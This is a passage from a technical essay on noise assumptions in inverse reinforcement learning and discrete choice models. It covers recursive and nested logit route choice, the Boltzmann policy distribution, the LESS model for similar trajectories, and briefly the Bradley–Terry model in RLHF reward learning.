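where s′ is the state that action a leads to and V is zero at the destination. The shocks themselves are still independent. The correlation arises between whole routes: two routes that begin together share the shock on the turn that leads to both, and if μ is small where they part, little noise is left to separate them. In the recursive logit, the V terms along a route cancel. Here each has a different divisor, so some of them remain, and through them the ratio of two routes' probabilities depends on which other routes exist.

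The change makes the model harder to compute. With z(s) = exp(V(s)/μ(s)), the recursion is

z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)/μ(s)) · z(s′)^(μ(s′)/μ(s))

which is linear only if neighbouring states have the same scale. Zimmermann and Frejinger explain that researchers therefore iterate, starting from the recursive logit's solution and computing V accurately only when the weights are close to their best values. The cost is still considerable. On a network of 42,384 links for cyclists, the recursive logit took one hour to estimate and the nested version took 336 hours, with only one more parameter.

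### The same recursion from entropy

Mai and colleagues reached this recursion from the other direction in 2019, by modifying the causal entropy. They start with a general function of the action probabilities and look for conditions that give the maximisation an explicit solution. Those conditions essentially leave one form:

H = E[ −Σₜ μ(sₜ) log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Randomness at a junction with μ = 0.5 counts half as much as randomness at a junction with μ = 1. Setting μ to 1 everywhere gives the ordinary causal entropy. The policy still has to match the demonstrator's average reward while maximising H.

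One can solve the problem backwards from the destination. At the last junction, the best probabilities maximise Σ π(a) [r(a) − μ log π(a)], which gives a logit with scale μ and a value of μ log Σ exp(r(a)/μ). That value is added to the reward of the turn leading to the junction, and the same argument applies one step earlier. With rewards in suitable units, the result is the nested recursive logit.

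The learning algorithm treats the scales as unknowns:

1. Make the reward a weighted sum of features, and make μ(s) a weighted sum of other features that describe how s connects to the rest of the network. The weights have to keep μ(s) positive.
2. Work from the last time step to the first, computing V at each state and its derivatives with respect to both sets of weights.
3. Use these values to compute the log-probability of every observed action and its gradient.
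4. Adjust both sets of weights to raise the total log-probability, and repeat.

Maximising the likelihood no longer matches the average features. Let M(s) be the total feature count that the model expects between s and the destination. The gradient of one trip's log-likelihood with respect to the reward weights is

Σₜ [ f(sₜ, aₜ) + M(sₜ₊₁) − M(sₜ) ] / μ(sₜ)

Each bracket measures how much a turn changed the expected total. If μ is 1 everywhere, the brackets add up to observed features minus expected features, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Otherwise, turns at junctions with a low μ get more weight. Mai and colleagues prove that their solution has the lowest worst-case prediction loss, but that loss multiplies the log-loss of each turn by μ(s). In their experiments, they score the models by ordinary log-likelihood, which the guarantee does not cover.

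### Three paths, out and back

Mai and colleagues illustrate the model with three paths that have the same total reward. One path is a single stretch worth −5. The other two share a first stretch worth −4, then split into separate stretches worth −1 each. The scale is μ at the fork and 1 everywhere else.

1. At the fork, V = μ log(2e^(−1/μ)) = −1 + μ log 2.
2. At the start, the shared stretch is therefore worth −4 − 1 + μ log 2 = −5 + μ log 2, compared with −5 for the separate path.
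3. The probability of the separate path is 1/(1 + 2^μ).

This is 1/3 when μ = 1, as in maximum-entropy IRL, and 0.41 when μ = 0.5. As μ approaches 0, it approaches 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the overlapping paths. A static nested logit with λ = μ gives the same probabilities.

IIA no longer holds either. Suppose μ = 0.5 and the last stretch of one overlapping path improves from −4 to 0. The ratio of the other overlapping path's probability to the separate path's probability then falls from almost 1 to 0.35 by the recursion (Mai and colleagues give 0.4). Under maximum-entropy IRL, the ratio would stay at 1.

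On the traveller's return trip, the two overlapping paths start separately and merge onto the shared stretch at the end. All three first turns are worth −5 and have independent shocks, so each path has probability 1/3 for every value of μ. The model can therefore treat two routes over a bridge as near-copies if they separate after the bridge, but not if they separate before it. Yet a driver who dreads the bridge has the same reason to avoid both routes in either direction.

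A scale that grows along the route means something different here than in a static model. In a static nested logit, a λ above 1 can make an improvement to one option attract people to another, which no random utility model with fixed errors allows. That behaviour can be sensible for a driver who learns the shocks junction by junction. Suppose traffic beyond a fork varies a lot, with μ = 2, and she sees it only on arrival. If a separate road is better than each of the two branch routes by 3, she takes each branch on 8.3% of her trips. Improving one branch by 1 raises the other's share to 9.8%, because she drives to the fork more often and sometimes finds the unimproved branch clearer. Her behaviour is consistent with a fixed reward at every step, although no random utility model in which she learns every shock before leaving could produce it.

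### What the experiments establish

Mai and colleagues used 1,832 trips by taxi drivers in a road network with 7,288 links, training their model on 80% of the trips and testing it on the rest. The reward had four features: left turns, U-turns, travel time and a constant. The scale depended on the number of links entering and leaving each state and on a measure of how much the routes through it overlap.

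| Taxi data | Maximum causal entropy | Generalised model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, training | −2074.3 | −1988.8 |
| Log-likelihood, test | −566.4 | −523.4 |
| Average match with the driver's route | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Trips matched at 90% or more | 63.5% | 67.1% |

The improvement holds on test trips, so overfitting does not explain it, but it is modest. The gain of 43 in log-likelihood over about 366 test trips raises the probability of a typical observed route by about 12%, and the gain in 90% matches amounts to about 13 trips. Mai and colleagues report one split of the data and no standard errors.

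The generalised model also had information that the ordinary model lacked, because the features describing connections and overlap were included in the generalised model's scale but not in the ordinary model's reward. Some of the gain may come from those features rather than from the noise model. An analyst could check this by adding them to the ordinary model's reward. The taxi drivers' true rewards are also unknown, so the better predictions do not establish that the generalised model's weights are closer to the drivers' preferences.

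Mai and colleagues also tested the models with a known reward, using a 5×5 grid where an agent travels between opposite corners. The goal has a reward of 0 and every other square has −10. The agent moves as intended 80% of the time and otherwise does something else at random. Both models could assign each square its own reward, and the generalised model could also assign each square its own scale. The researchers trained both models on 160 trajectories and tested them on 40. The generalised model improved the test log-likelihood from −533.1 to −241.9, but both models had the same most likely path, so their matching scores were identical. The generalised model's rewards were closer to the true ones, with similar negative values on most squares, though it missed five squares near the bottom of the grid.

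The trajectories came from an optimal policy that Mai and colleagues computed by value iteration, so the agent made no errors, correlated or independent. All the randomness came from slips, which are part of the environment. Noise close to zero in every square describes such an agent best. The generalised model has 25 extra parameters that let it lower the noise scale one square at a time. The better fit may therefore reflect this flexibility, and the experiment cannot show that the model detects correlation.

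The baseline may also have fallen short of its best fit. Its training log-likelihood of −1984.2 is −12.4 per trajectory. A trajectory takes about eleven moves, because the goal is eight squares away and the agent sometimes slips. Under the true reward and noise of scale 1, an action that wastes a move is about 10 worse than a good one, so nearly all the probability goes to the one or two moves towards the goal. Each move the agent made would then have a probability of about a half or more, giving a log-likelihood of roughly −7.6 per trajectory or better. A maximum-likelihood fit that could have returned the true reward should score at least this well. The search for the baseline's weights may have stopped early, in which case the comparison exaggerates the generalised model's advantage.

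### Correlated shocks within one decision

Another approach keeps the shocks independent from step to step but correlates them across the actions available at each step. Rust's derivation requires only the expected value of the best action, which can be calculated using McFadden's generalised extreme-value family. With yₐ = exp(Q(s, a)) and shocks shifted to have mean zero, V(s) = log G(y) for any function G that meets McFadden's conditions. McFadden also gives a formula for the probability of each action. With the nested logit's G, turns in the same nest have correlated shocks. The rest of the dynamic model stays the same. Tran and colleagues note that transport researchers have put such structures into recursive models. One of these, Mai's 2016 recursive cross-nested logit, allows nests to overlap.

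This approach can handle the return trip in the three-path example. If the two first turns that lead to the shared stretch form a nest, the separate path again has probability 1/(1 + 2^λ). But the nest suits only some destinations. If the traveller's destination is before the shared stretch, those turns no longer have much in common. An analyst would have to specify nests separately for each junction and destination, or find features that predict when two turns lead to the same place.

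In sequential models, a wrong assumption about correlation can affect the inferred reward of roads that have no near-copies themselves. Suppose the traveller on the outbound trip regards the two branches after the fork as one and takes the separate path half the time. The analyst knows from other trips that the separate path is worth −5 and each branch is worth −1. In the recursive logit, the value of reaching the fork is −1 + log 2, or −0.31. To match her choices, the model needs a reward of −4.69 for the shared stretch leading to the fork, instead of the true −4. The analyst therefore mistakes her indifference to having a second branch for extra dislike of the shared stretch. If one branch closes, the model predicts that she will take the separate path on 67% of trips, but she still takes it on half.

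A taste that stays fixed throughout a trip can represent a dread of the bridge more directly. In the mixed recursive logit, the analyst draws the reward weights before departure, solves the recursion for those weights and averages the resulting route probabilities over many draws. If the value of the shared stretch varies between trips with a standard deviation of 2, the separate path's share in the three-path example rises from 33% to about 39%. The share is the same in both directions because the driver already knows how she feels about the stretch when she leaves home. Solving the recursion for each draw adds computation. For a network of 7,459 links, Zimmermann and Frejinger list estimation times of 30 hours for the nested recursive logit, 72 for the cross-nested version and 72 to 120 for the mixed version. These times come from separate papers, so the hardware and code may differ. In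 one study of daily activities, researchers estimated a mixed model with 48 parameters in three hours on a network with millions of links, but the network had no loops and they used a sample of the alternatives.

Another option, which Tran and colleagues describe, is perturbed utility route choice, which has no shocks at individual junctions. It finds the flow x on every link that maximises u · x − Ω(x), where u contains the link utilities and Ω is a convex penalty that spreads traffic out. Overlapping routes affect each other because they use the same link flows. For example, suppose Ω is the sum of each link's length times its squared flow, and the three paths have equal length and utility. If two of them share a stretch that makes up 80% of their length, the separate path gets 47% of the traffic, whichever direction people travel. With no shared stretch, it gets a third. A drawback is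 that many different sets of route flows can produce the same link flows, so a fitted model need not determine which routes people take or how their tastes differ.

### Errors that last

Rust's model assumes that, given the current observed state, current shocks are independent of past ones. But if a mechanic notices a bus engine fault that isn't in the records, the fault will probably still be there next month, which makes the shocks correlated over time. If the model allows for this correlation, the decision-maker's state has to include the current shock, because it helps her predict future payoffs. The probability of a sequence of choices is also no longer a product of separate terms, so the analyst has to integrate over every possible history of the unseen shocks.

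An analyst who ignores persistence can mistake a lasting taste for a dislike of switching. Suppose drivers choose between two routes every day. Half of them have a permanent taste worth 2 for the first route, and half have the same taste for the second. Each route's reward also gets a new, independent Gumbel error every day. Each driver then takes her favourite route on 88% of days and repeats the previous day's choice 79% of the time. An analyst who assumes that everyone has the same reward and that errors are independent across days can explain the repetition only with a reward for taking yesterday's route, estimated at log(0.79/0.21), or about 1.3.

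The two explanations lead to different predictions. Suppose the first route closes for a week, so everybody takes the second. On the day the first route reopens, half of drivers will use it, because their tastes have not changed. The analyst expects only 21% to use it, because he thinks the rest will repeat the previous day's choice. He would also overestimate how hard it is for drivers to adapt to a new road.

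Rawat and Rust describe ways to relax the assumption that errors are independent. Gregor Reich's 2018 method computes the integral over the unseen shocks recursively, one period at a time, and can handle serially correlated shocks, though Rawat and Rust still consider such methods burdensome. In 2009, Susumu Imai and colleagues, and separately Andriy Norets, introduced Bayesian methods that simulate the unseen shocks together with the parameters. The simulation updates the value function gradually, so the analyst doesn't have to solve the whole decision problem for every set of parameters. These methods can also relax the assumption that shocks follow an extreme-value distribution.

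### Drawing a policy once

Laidlaw and Dragan model persistence without specifying a process for the shocks. In their Boltzmann policy distribution, a person draws an entire policy once and then keeps to it. The probability density of policy π is

p(π) ∝ p₀(π) exp(J(π)/σ)

where J(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward, σ sets how much reward matters, and p₀ is a starting distribution that draws the action probabilities at each state independently. In maximum-entropy IRL, once we know the current state, earlier actions do not help to predict the next one. Here they do, because they reveal which policy the person drew.

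The starting distribution is a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α, which controls how decisive people are. When two routes have equal rewards, the reward term makes no difference. If a driver has taken the first route n times in a row, the model predicts that she will take it again with probability (α + n)/(2α + n). With α = 0.2, the value Laidlaw and Dragan used, this is 86% after one day and 95% after four. With α = 1, it is 67% and 83%. A very large α keeps the prediction near 50%.

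For larger problems, nobody can calculate the distribution exactly. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes the state and a random vector and returns action probabilities. Each value of the vector corresponds to one policy. They train the network to earn a high reward while keeping the policies diverse. A second network, trained to distinguish the policies from draws of p₀, measures diversity. To predict a person's behaviour, they either infer the vector from her past actions or train a sequence model on simulated people to predict the next action directly.

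The first test of the method used simulated people who carried apples around an obstacle in a grid. Each person had a usual side to pass on and took it between 50% and 100% of the time. The policy distribution predicted their actions better than Boltzmann rationality did, especially for the most consistent people. It did better even for people who picked a side at random, because everyone walked straight to their goal, while Boltzmann rationality allowed for changes of direction. So some of the improvement did not come from tracking which side a person preferred.

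The test on real behaviour used recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, Boltzmann rationality predicted actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted them almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other human players, even though its only human data were the player's earlier actions in the same game, which lasted less than three minutes. This is good evidence that people's deviations from the best policy persist, at least over a few minutes in this game.

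Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to cooperate with simulated humans from each model, then tested them with a stand-in for a human player, which had been trained on recordings. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three kitchens. But giving the partners a memory of the other player's actions made little difference, even though they need memory to adapt to that player's persistent habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may be harder to train. Alternatively, the partners may have benefited mainly from practising with a wide variety of players.

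In all these experiments the reward was known. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference because it predicts behaviour better, but they leave that to future work. Inference would raise a new difficulty if a driver never changes her policy. Watching her for long enough reveals that policy exactly, but it is still only one draw from the distribution. If two rewards could both have produced it, recording more days of the same trips won't rule either out.

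The policy distribution also doesn't correct for near-copies. If a motorway and three almost identical side streets have equal rewards, the starting distribution gives each a quarter of the trips on average, as the logit does. It doesn't necessarily connect similar situations either. Suppose a driver crosses the same bridge on separate trips to work and to the gym, and neither trip affects the other. The total reward is then a sum of two independent parts and p₀ is independent across states, so in the exact model, her avoiding the bridge on the way to work gives no information about what she will do on the way to the gym. The neural network that approximates the model might still link the two trips, because it tends to give similar outputs for similar states.

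### How far the Gumbel assumption still prevails

Independent Gumbel noise was still the standard assumption in 2026, although alternatives had existed for years. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust call the extreme-value assumption restrictive and say it persists because it gives simple formulas for choice probabilities and expected values. Much recent work has gone into handling larger problems. For example, they describe a 2025 estimator by Nguyen that uses neural networks to approximate the value function, within a framework that still starts from the log-sum.

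Transport research has moved furthest from the assumption of independent errors, with its nested, cross-nested and mixed recursive models, but some of its newer methods make the reward more flexible without changing the error model. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* replaces the linear reward with a neural network that also depends on the destination, and it predicts routes in Shanghai taxi data better than conventional models. Such a reward can account for correlation by assigning a lower value to a road that leads to many nearly identical routes to a particular destination. Tran and colleagues caution that a neural representation can improve predictions without identifying the source of correlation. They ask analysts to state which kind of correlation a model represents and which test of substitution would distinguish it from a model with independent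 errors.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, relax nearly everything else. Their method lets the reward and the transitions take almost any form and still provides valid confidence intervals, but it keeps the independent Gumbel shocks. It uses log π(a | s) as a substitute for the reward, which gives the right difference in value between any two policies if the shocks are as assumed. For the earlier driver with three near-identical side streets, always taking the motorway comes out 1.10 better than always taking one of them, even if she is indifferent, and with more data the confidence interval narrows around that wrong figure.

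## Does correcting for similar trajectories recover preferences better?

A robot arm can carry a mug across a table along infinitely many paths, and almost every path has others very like it, so nobody could sort them into nests by hand. Bobu and colleagues, who ran the study of routes to the left and right of an obstacle, proposed a model called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), which makes a trajectory less probable the more similar trajectories there are. A path that goes through a narrow gap between two obstacles, or brings the arm close to the limit of a joint, has few similar paths, while a path through open space has many.

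### The attribute rule

LESS starts from a repair to Luce's model that Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, call the attribute rule. It treats an option as a bundle of attributes. Attribute x has a value w(x), and its intensity s(x, o) measures how strongly option o has it, usually just 1 or 0. The probability of choosing o is

P(o) = Σₓ [w(x) / Σ w(x′)] · [s(x, o) / Σ s(x, o′)]

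The outer sum is over the attributes of o. The first denominator is the total value of all the attributes on the menu, and the second is the total intensity of x across all the options. The chooser uses Luce's rule to pick an attribute, then uses it again to pick an option that has that attribute.

Suppose the attribute "bus" has a value of 3 and "train" has a value of 2. A traveller choosing between one bus and the train then takes the bus 60% of the time. If there are three buses of different colours, she takes each one 20% of the time and still takes the train 40% of the time. Options can also share some attributes but not others. Suppose one airline flies to two destinations that a traveller likes equally, and two rivals each fly to a different one of them. The first airline gets 75% of her trips when it competes with either rival alone and 50% when it competes with both. A logit that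 fits the two pairwise choices would predict 60% when all three airlines compete.

Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model and that attribute rules can approximate any random utility model. Attribute rules can therefore approximate any pattern of correlated errors. They also obey regularity, so they cannot produce the attraction effect.

The attribute rule can be extended to decisions made in steps. Suppose a driver is choosing among four equally good car parks and doesn't care how she gets there. At a junction she can enter the first car park directly, take a road that leads to the second and fourth, or take another that leads to the second, third and fourth. A logit at every turn counts each of the six routes separately, so it gives the first car park 1/6 of her trips. The attribute rule counts each car park once, however many routes lead to it, and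 gives the first 1/4.

### From attributes to density

Bobu and colleagues adapt the rule to trajectories in three steps.

1. Treat the whole feature vector φ(ξ) of a trajectory ξ as its only attribute, with value e^(R(φ(ξ))). The intensity is 1 for trajectories with exactly those features and 0 for all others. Trajectories with identical features then share the probability of a single option.
2. Exact matches are rare in a continuous space, so replace the 1 or 0 with a similarity that falls smoothly with distance: s(φ, ξ′) = exp(−‖φ − φ(ξ′)‖² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)). The bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar.
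3. Add up the similarity between ξ and every trajectory ξ′ to get a density ρ(ξ), and divide by it:

p(ξ) ∝ e^(R(φ(ξ))) / ρ(ξ)

The LESS paper chooses the bandwidth σ by maximising the likelihood of a sample of trajectories under the density estimated from that same sample. As printed, the formula counts each trajectory as its own neighbour, so the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero. A working version has to leave each trajectory out of its own density estimate or restrict the range of σ it searches. The choice of σ matters because the correction vanishes at both extremes, reducing LESS to the ordinary logit. With a tiny bandwidth, trajectories with different features have no neighbours, and with a huge one they all have equally many.

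### Why LESS is not a model of correlated errors

Taking the logarithm gives

log p(ξ) = R(φ(ξ)) − log ρ(ξ) + constant

The density in LESS depends on which trajectories are available but not on the reward weights, so LESS is a logit with a fixed offset for each trajectory, and its errors are still independent. This is much like the path-size corrections used in transport research. The C-logit also has this form, but it uses shared length instead of closeness in features.

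This affects predictions about substitution. Suppose the driver likes the motorway and three near-identical side streets equally, and LESS assigns a probability of one half to the motorway and one sixth to each side street. If her reward for one side street rises by 1.10 and the similarities stay the same, LESS predicts 37.5% for that street and 37.5% for the motorway. If the side streets' errors were almost identical, the improved street would take nearly all the trips from the other side streets, and the motorway's share would fall to 25%.

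In the attribute rule, an option gets probability from every attribute it has. The second step of the derivation keeps only the term for the trajectory's own feature vector, so LESS loses regularity, as the path-size logit does, and adding a trajectory can raise another's predicted share. If A and B split the trips evenly, adding a trajectory that almost nobody takes but that has a similarity of 0.8 to B (where 1 means identical features) raises B's density to 1.8 and A's predicted share from 50% to 64%. This can happen only when the reward changes steeply over distances at which the kernel still counts trajectories as similar.

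Whether LESS recovers a better reward than the logit depends on how strongly the errors correlate. When choices follow a nested logit with m near-copies, the logit overestimates the isolated option's relative reward by (1 − λ) log m, as shown earlier, while LESS with a density of m underestimates it by λ log m. LESS is therefore more accurate only when λ is below 0.5. At λ = 0.5, the two errors are equally large. For the driver with three side streets, the motorway's true reward is then 0.55 higher than a side street's, but the logit estimates a difference of 1.10 and LESS estimates no difference.

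A smooth kernel can give a smaller correction, but not the right one everywhere. With λ = 0.5, three side streets need a pairwise similarity of 0.37 to produce the right offset, while ten need 0.24. A bandwidth that suits one group would be wrong for the other, even if the streets in both groups are equally far apart in features.

### How to count trajectories

LESS can also be seen as a maximum-entropy model that counts trajectories differently. In the general form that Snoswell and colleagues derive, an analyst picks a reference distribution q and finds the distribution closest to it that matches the average features. The solution is

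p(ξ) = q(ξ) e^(R(ξ)) / Z

In all three methods below, q describes the behaviour the analyst expects from someone with no preferences, and the inferred reward explains how the observed behaviour differs from it. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL gives every route on a fixed road network the same q. Relative-entropy IRL, a related method, also includes a baseline policy in q. LESS in effect makes q proportional to 1/ρ.

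When trajectories form a continuum, "equally likely" has no meaning until the analyst picks coordinates. Suppose a driver covers 10 km at a steady speed, and every speed between 30 and 60 km/h is equally common on her trips. An analyst who uses speed as the coordinate infers no preference. A second analyst, who uses travel time, expects a driver without preferences to take every time between 10 and 20 minutes equally often. Such a driver would exceed 45 km/h on a third of her trips, but this one exceeds it on half. With travel time as the only reward feature, he infers that each additional minute lowers her reward by 0.14. Observing more trips would not settle the disagreement, because the analysts already agree on how often she drives at each speed.

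With many samples and a small bandwidth, LESS gives equal weight to equal regions of feature space instead of to equal numbers of trajectories. This removes the dependence on coordinates once the features are fixed, but the analyst still has to choose between speed and time as the feature, and the two choices give different results. Units also matter because the kernel uses one bandwidth for the whole feature vector. Recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes it count a hundred times as much in the similarity.

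Gul and colleagues would object to judging similarity by the robot's features, because in their theory attributes depend on how the chooser sees the options. A traveller who cares about colour does not regard a red bus and a yellow bus as duplicates, however alike they are physically, so an analyst has to infer the attributes from her choices. Their proof that this is possible assumes a very rich set of options, including several that have just one attribute each. Demonstrations of a single task from one start to one goal are far too limited to meet that assumption.

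The best routes in the left–right study were equally long. If length were the only feature, LESS would treat one left route and three right routes as four copies of one route and predict 25% for the left, as a logit with equal rewards does. It can predict about half only if the features include the side of the obstacle, which need not affect the reward. Bobu and colleagues let similarity depend on such features. But many features have no effect on the reward, and the analyst has to decide which of them make two paths feel alike to a person.

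A robot can also infer the wrong reward because it misjudges which trajectories are available to the person. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) describes this problem in robots that learn from people who cannot demonstrate everything they want. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that in the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one available and updates strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. LESS reduces the influence of having many similar trajectories on the robot's list, but it does not remove trajectories that the person could not have taken or never considered.

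### What people chose

For the left–right study, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who failed an attention test. Each participant saw one grid with an obstacle in the middle. The control group chose between two equally short routes, one on each side, and a worse route through the obstacle that served as the attention test. The other group of 37 people had two additional routes on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns as the original right-hand route.

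From the control group's 47.5% share for the left route, the researchers estimated how much people liked each side and derived predictions for the second group:

| Second group | Share going left |
|---|---|
| Logit prediction | 23% |
| LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| Observed | 41% |

The result differed significantly from the logit's prediction (p < 0.05) but not from LESS's (p = 0.4). The first comparison doesn't account for sampling error in the control group. The second only weakly supports LESS, because a sample of 37 can be too small to detect a large discrepancy. Bobu and colleagues therefore also ran an equivalence test to estimate how far the true shares could plausibly be from the prediction. For LESS, the test ruled out only differences of more than about 16 percentage points.

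The earlier estimate of λ for this study, about 0.24, was calculated from the published percentages and is not reported in the paper. A nested logit predicts that the log odds of going left will be λ log 3 lower in the second group, and they were 0.26 lower. LESS makes the same prediction here as a nested logit with λ near 0, while the logit corresponds to λ = 1. The estimate slightly favours LESS, but a 95% interval that allows for sampling error in both groups runs from about −0.6 to 1.1, so neither model can be excluded.

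The experiment also did not test the kernel or the rule for choosing its bandwidth, because the researchers set the densities by hand, at one for the left route and three for each right route. Both models predicted that people who went right would divide evenly among the three routes, but participants favoured one, perhaps because it stayed further from the obstacle.

### Simulated demonstrators

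To test whether LESS infers rewards better, Bobu and colleagues simulated demonstrators so that they would know the true rewards. In a grid with two objects, each simulated demonstrator had to teach a robot whether to stay close to each object or avoid it. The researchers drew demonstrations from the logit model and from LESS, using eight reward functions and 150 random seeds, which made 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each model. They then used both models to infer the reward from every set.

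Each model did best on data it had generated, giving the true reward a higher probability and ranking it first more often. These differences were highly significant, but they are weak evidence about people, because no method can pick the right reward more often than Bayesian inference with the correct choice model when the true rewards are as common as the prior assumes. The simulation does show that the two models differ enough to affect inference in a small grid. Matching the model to the demonstrator helped on average, but for at least one of the eight rewards the logit did better than LESS on data from LESS, and for at least one the reverse was true.

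Bobu and colleagues also simulated a robot that did not know everything that makes trajectories similar. The simulated people judged similarity partly by a path's average horizontal and vertical position, which did not affect their reward, and the robot ignored both. LESS still inferred the reward better than the logit. But LESS had an advantage because it generated all the demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues say they take the result "with a grain of salt". If people noticed a feature that set every path apart, they would behave almost as the logit predicts even if they followed LESS, and the logit might then infer their reward better.

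The missing features in this test affected only how similar the trajectories were. The simulation did not include missing features that affect reward, such as a driver's unrecorded dread of a bridge, which changes her reward for every route that crosses it.

### Learning too much or too little

Bobu and colleagues explain the difference between the models by the number of paths similar to the one demonstrated. The logit learns too little from a path with many similar alternatives, because it treats the person's choice as partly due to their number, but it learns too much from an isolated path.

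Suppose an analyst considers two hypotheses equally likely: the driver values the motorway 1 unit more than each of three near-identical side streets, or she values each side street 1 unit more than the motorway. If she takes the motorway, LESS, which treats the side streets as one option, gives odds of 2.7 to 1 that she prefers it, while the logit gives 4.4 to 1. If she takes a side street, LESS gives odds of 2.7 to 1 that she prefers those, while the logit gives only 1.7 to 1.

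The rule has exceptions, because the analyst's beliefs shift according to how much more probable the choice was under one hypothesis than the other, not how improbable it was overall. In one exception, the menu also includes a ferry. On the first hypothesis, the driver dislikes the ferry by 2 and likes all the roads equally. On the second, she likes every option equally. She takes the motorway, which is still isolated. LESS gives odds of 1.4 to 1 for the first hypothesis and the logit gives 1.2 to 1, so this time an analyst using the logit learns less from the choice. The logit leads the analyst to infer too much from isolated choices when the favoured hypothesis gives the crowded options relatively low rewards, as in the first example.

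With several demonstrations, crowding can change which reward the robot infers. In one simulated set, two paths passed close to the lower object and lay in a fairly crowded region, while the others avoided both objects and lay in a sparse region. LESS left it uncertain whether the person avoids both objects or only the upper one. The logit model inferred with high confidence that she avoids both, which was correct. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the logit model would have been confident and wrong if the two paths near the lower object had been the isolated ones.

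They describe the logit as giving more influence to demonstrations in sparse regions, but the formulas work differently. For n demonstrations, the log-likelihood under either model is

Σ R(φ(ξᵢ)) − n log Z + constant

In both the logit and LESS, each demonstration adds its own reward to the log-likelihood with the same weight. The demonstration's density only adds a constant, because it does not depend on the reward weights, so the two models differ only in the normalizer Z. In the logit, Z is the sum of e^R over all trajectories. It is therefore large for any reward that rates regions with many similar trajectories highly, which lowers that reward's likelihood. LESS divides each term in the sum by the trajectory's density, which removes most of this penalty.

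### A robot arm and twelve people

In the last experiment, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand while it carried a coffee mug. They had to keep the mug close to the table in one task, away from a laptop in another and away from their own body in a third. The robot inferred how much each person cared about the relevant distance, a second distance and smooth motion.

The sum of e^R over every possible motion of such an arm can't be computed, so the robot has to estimate this normalizer, Z, from a sample. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to draw trajectories uniformly at random and average their exponentiated rewards. This average estimates Z up to a constant factor, the volume of the trajectory space, which cancels when the robot compares rewards. The method assumes that the robot knows the space of possible trajectories,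 and what counts as uniform again depends on the coordinates. If the sampler produces too many paths of one kind, a logit model that ignores this treats the extra paths as real options. LESS divides by a density estimated from the same sample, which partly cancels the excess.

Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples each of 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories and repeated the inference with every sample. They did not know the participants' true rewards, so they measured how much the ten results at each size differed by adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between all pairs. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a robot that ignored the demonstrations and always returned its prior would get a perfect score.

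With one demonstration at a time, LESS was more consistent in the laptop task for samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000. LESS also did better overall in the table task. In the third task, the models differed significantly only at 1,000 trajectories, and the researchers suggest that the demonstrations for this task may have been more ambiguous.

The result reversed when the robot learned from all 12 people's demonstrations together. LESS was then less consistent than the logit, most clearly with the smallest samples, though both became more consistent as the samples grew. Bobu and colleagues think a few of the 12 demonstrations usually fall in sparse regions and dominate the logit's answer whichever sample it uses. In the formula above, pooling multiplies log Z by 12, so the logit's penalty on rewards that favour crowded regions may overwhelm the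 differences between samples. Its answer could then be consistently wrong. LESS may also do worse because it has to estimate a density from as few as ten trajectories. The researchers did not test these explanations, and they leave open whether the logit is preferable when demonstrations are numerous and varied. IRL studies often pool many trips, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their taxi data, so this result may be more relevant to such studies than the one that favoured LESS.

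### Later work

Researchers have cited LESS more than they have tested it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* lists indifference between similar options among recent improvements to models of human behaviour, alongside risk aversion and hyperbolic discounting, but then studies a different error. The 2023 paper on normalising functions still averages exponentiated rewards without dividing by a density. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the left–right study with a larger sample, or an experiment that compares LESS with a nested logit on people's choices.

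The Boltzmann policy distribution, which Anca Dragan developed with Cassidy Laidlaw after co-writing LESS, also needs a reference distribution. Laidlaw and Dragan explicitly present theirs as a choice that weights policies before the reward has any influence, and they could check it against the Overcooked recordings because they knew the game's reward. But the people who guided the robot arm had only a verbal instruction, so nobody knows how much each of them cared about keeping the mug away from the laptop.

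## Does the same fault affect rewards learned from comparisons of chatbot answers?

Companies that train chatbots also infer a reward from choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. The developers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer y and returns a number r(y). They then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

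The usual assumption about noise is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(y₁ over y₂) = e^(r(y₁)) / (e^(r(y₁)) + e^(r(y₂)))

which is the logit with two options. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview published in October, derives it from independent Gumbel errors and notes its heavy use in RLHF. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, treat it as a special case of the Plackett–Luce model for rankings, in which a person picks the best answer by a logit, then the best of the rest, and so on. They point out that maximum-entropy IRL assumes the same model. One difference is that the choices in RLHF come from many people, so the errors largely represent disagreement between annotators.

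When someone compares only two answers, correlated errors inflate the reward gap, as shown earlier, but keep its sign. When someone chooses among three or more, as when a customer-service agent sends one of several replies drafted by a chatbot, correlated errors can cause the worse mistake seen in the example of the near-identical side streets.

### Dogs, cats and felines

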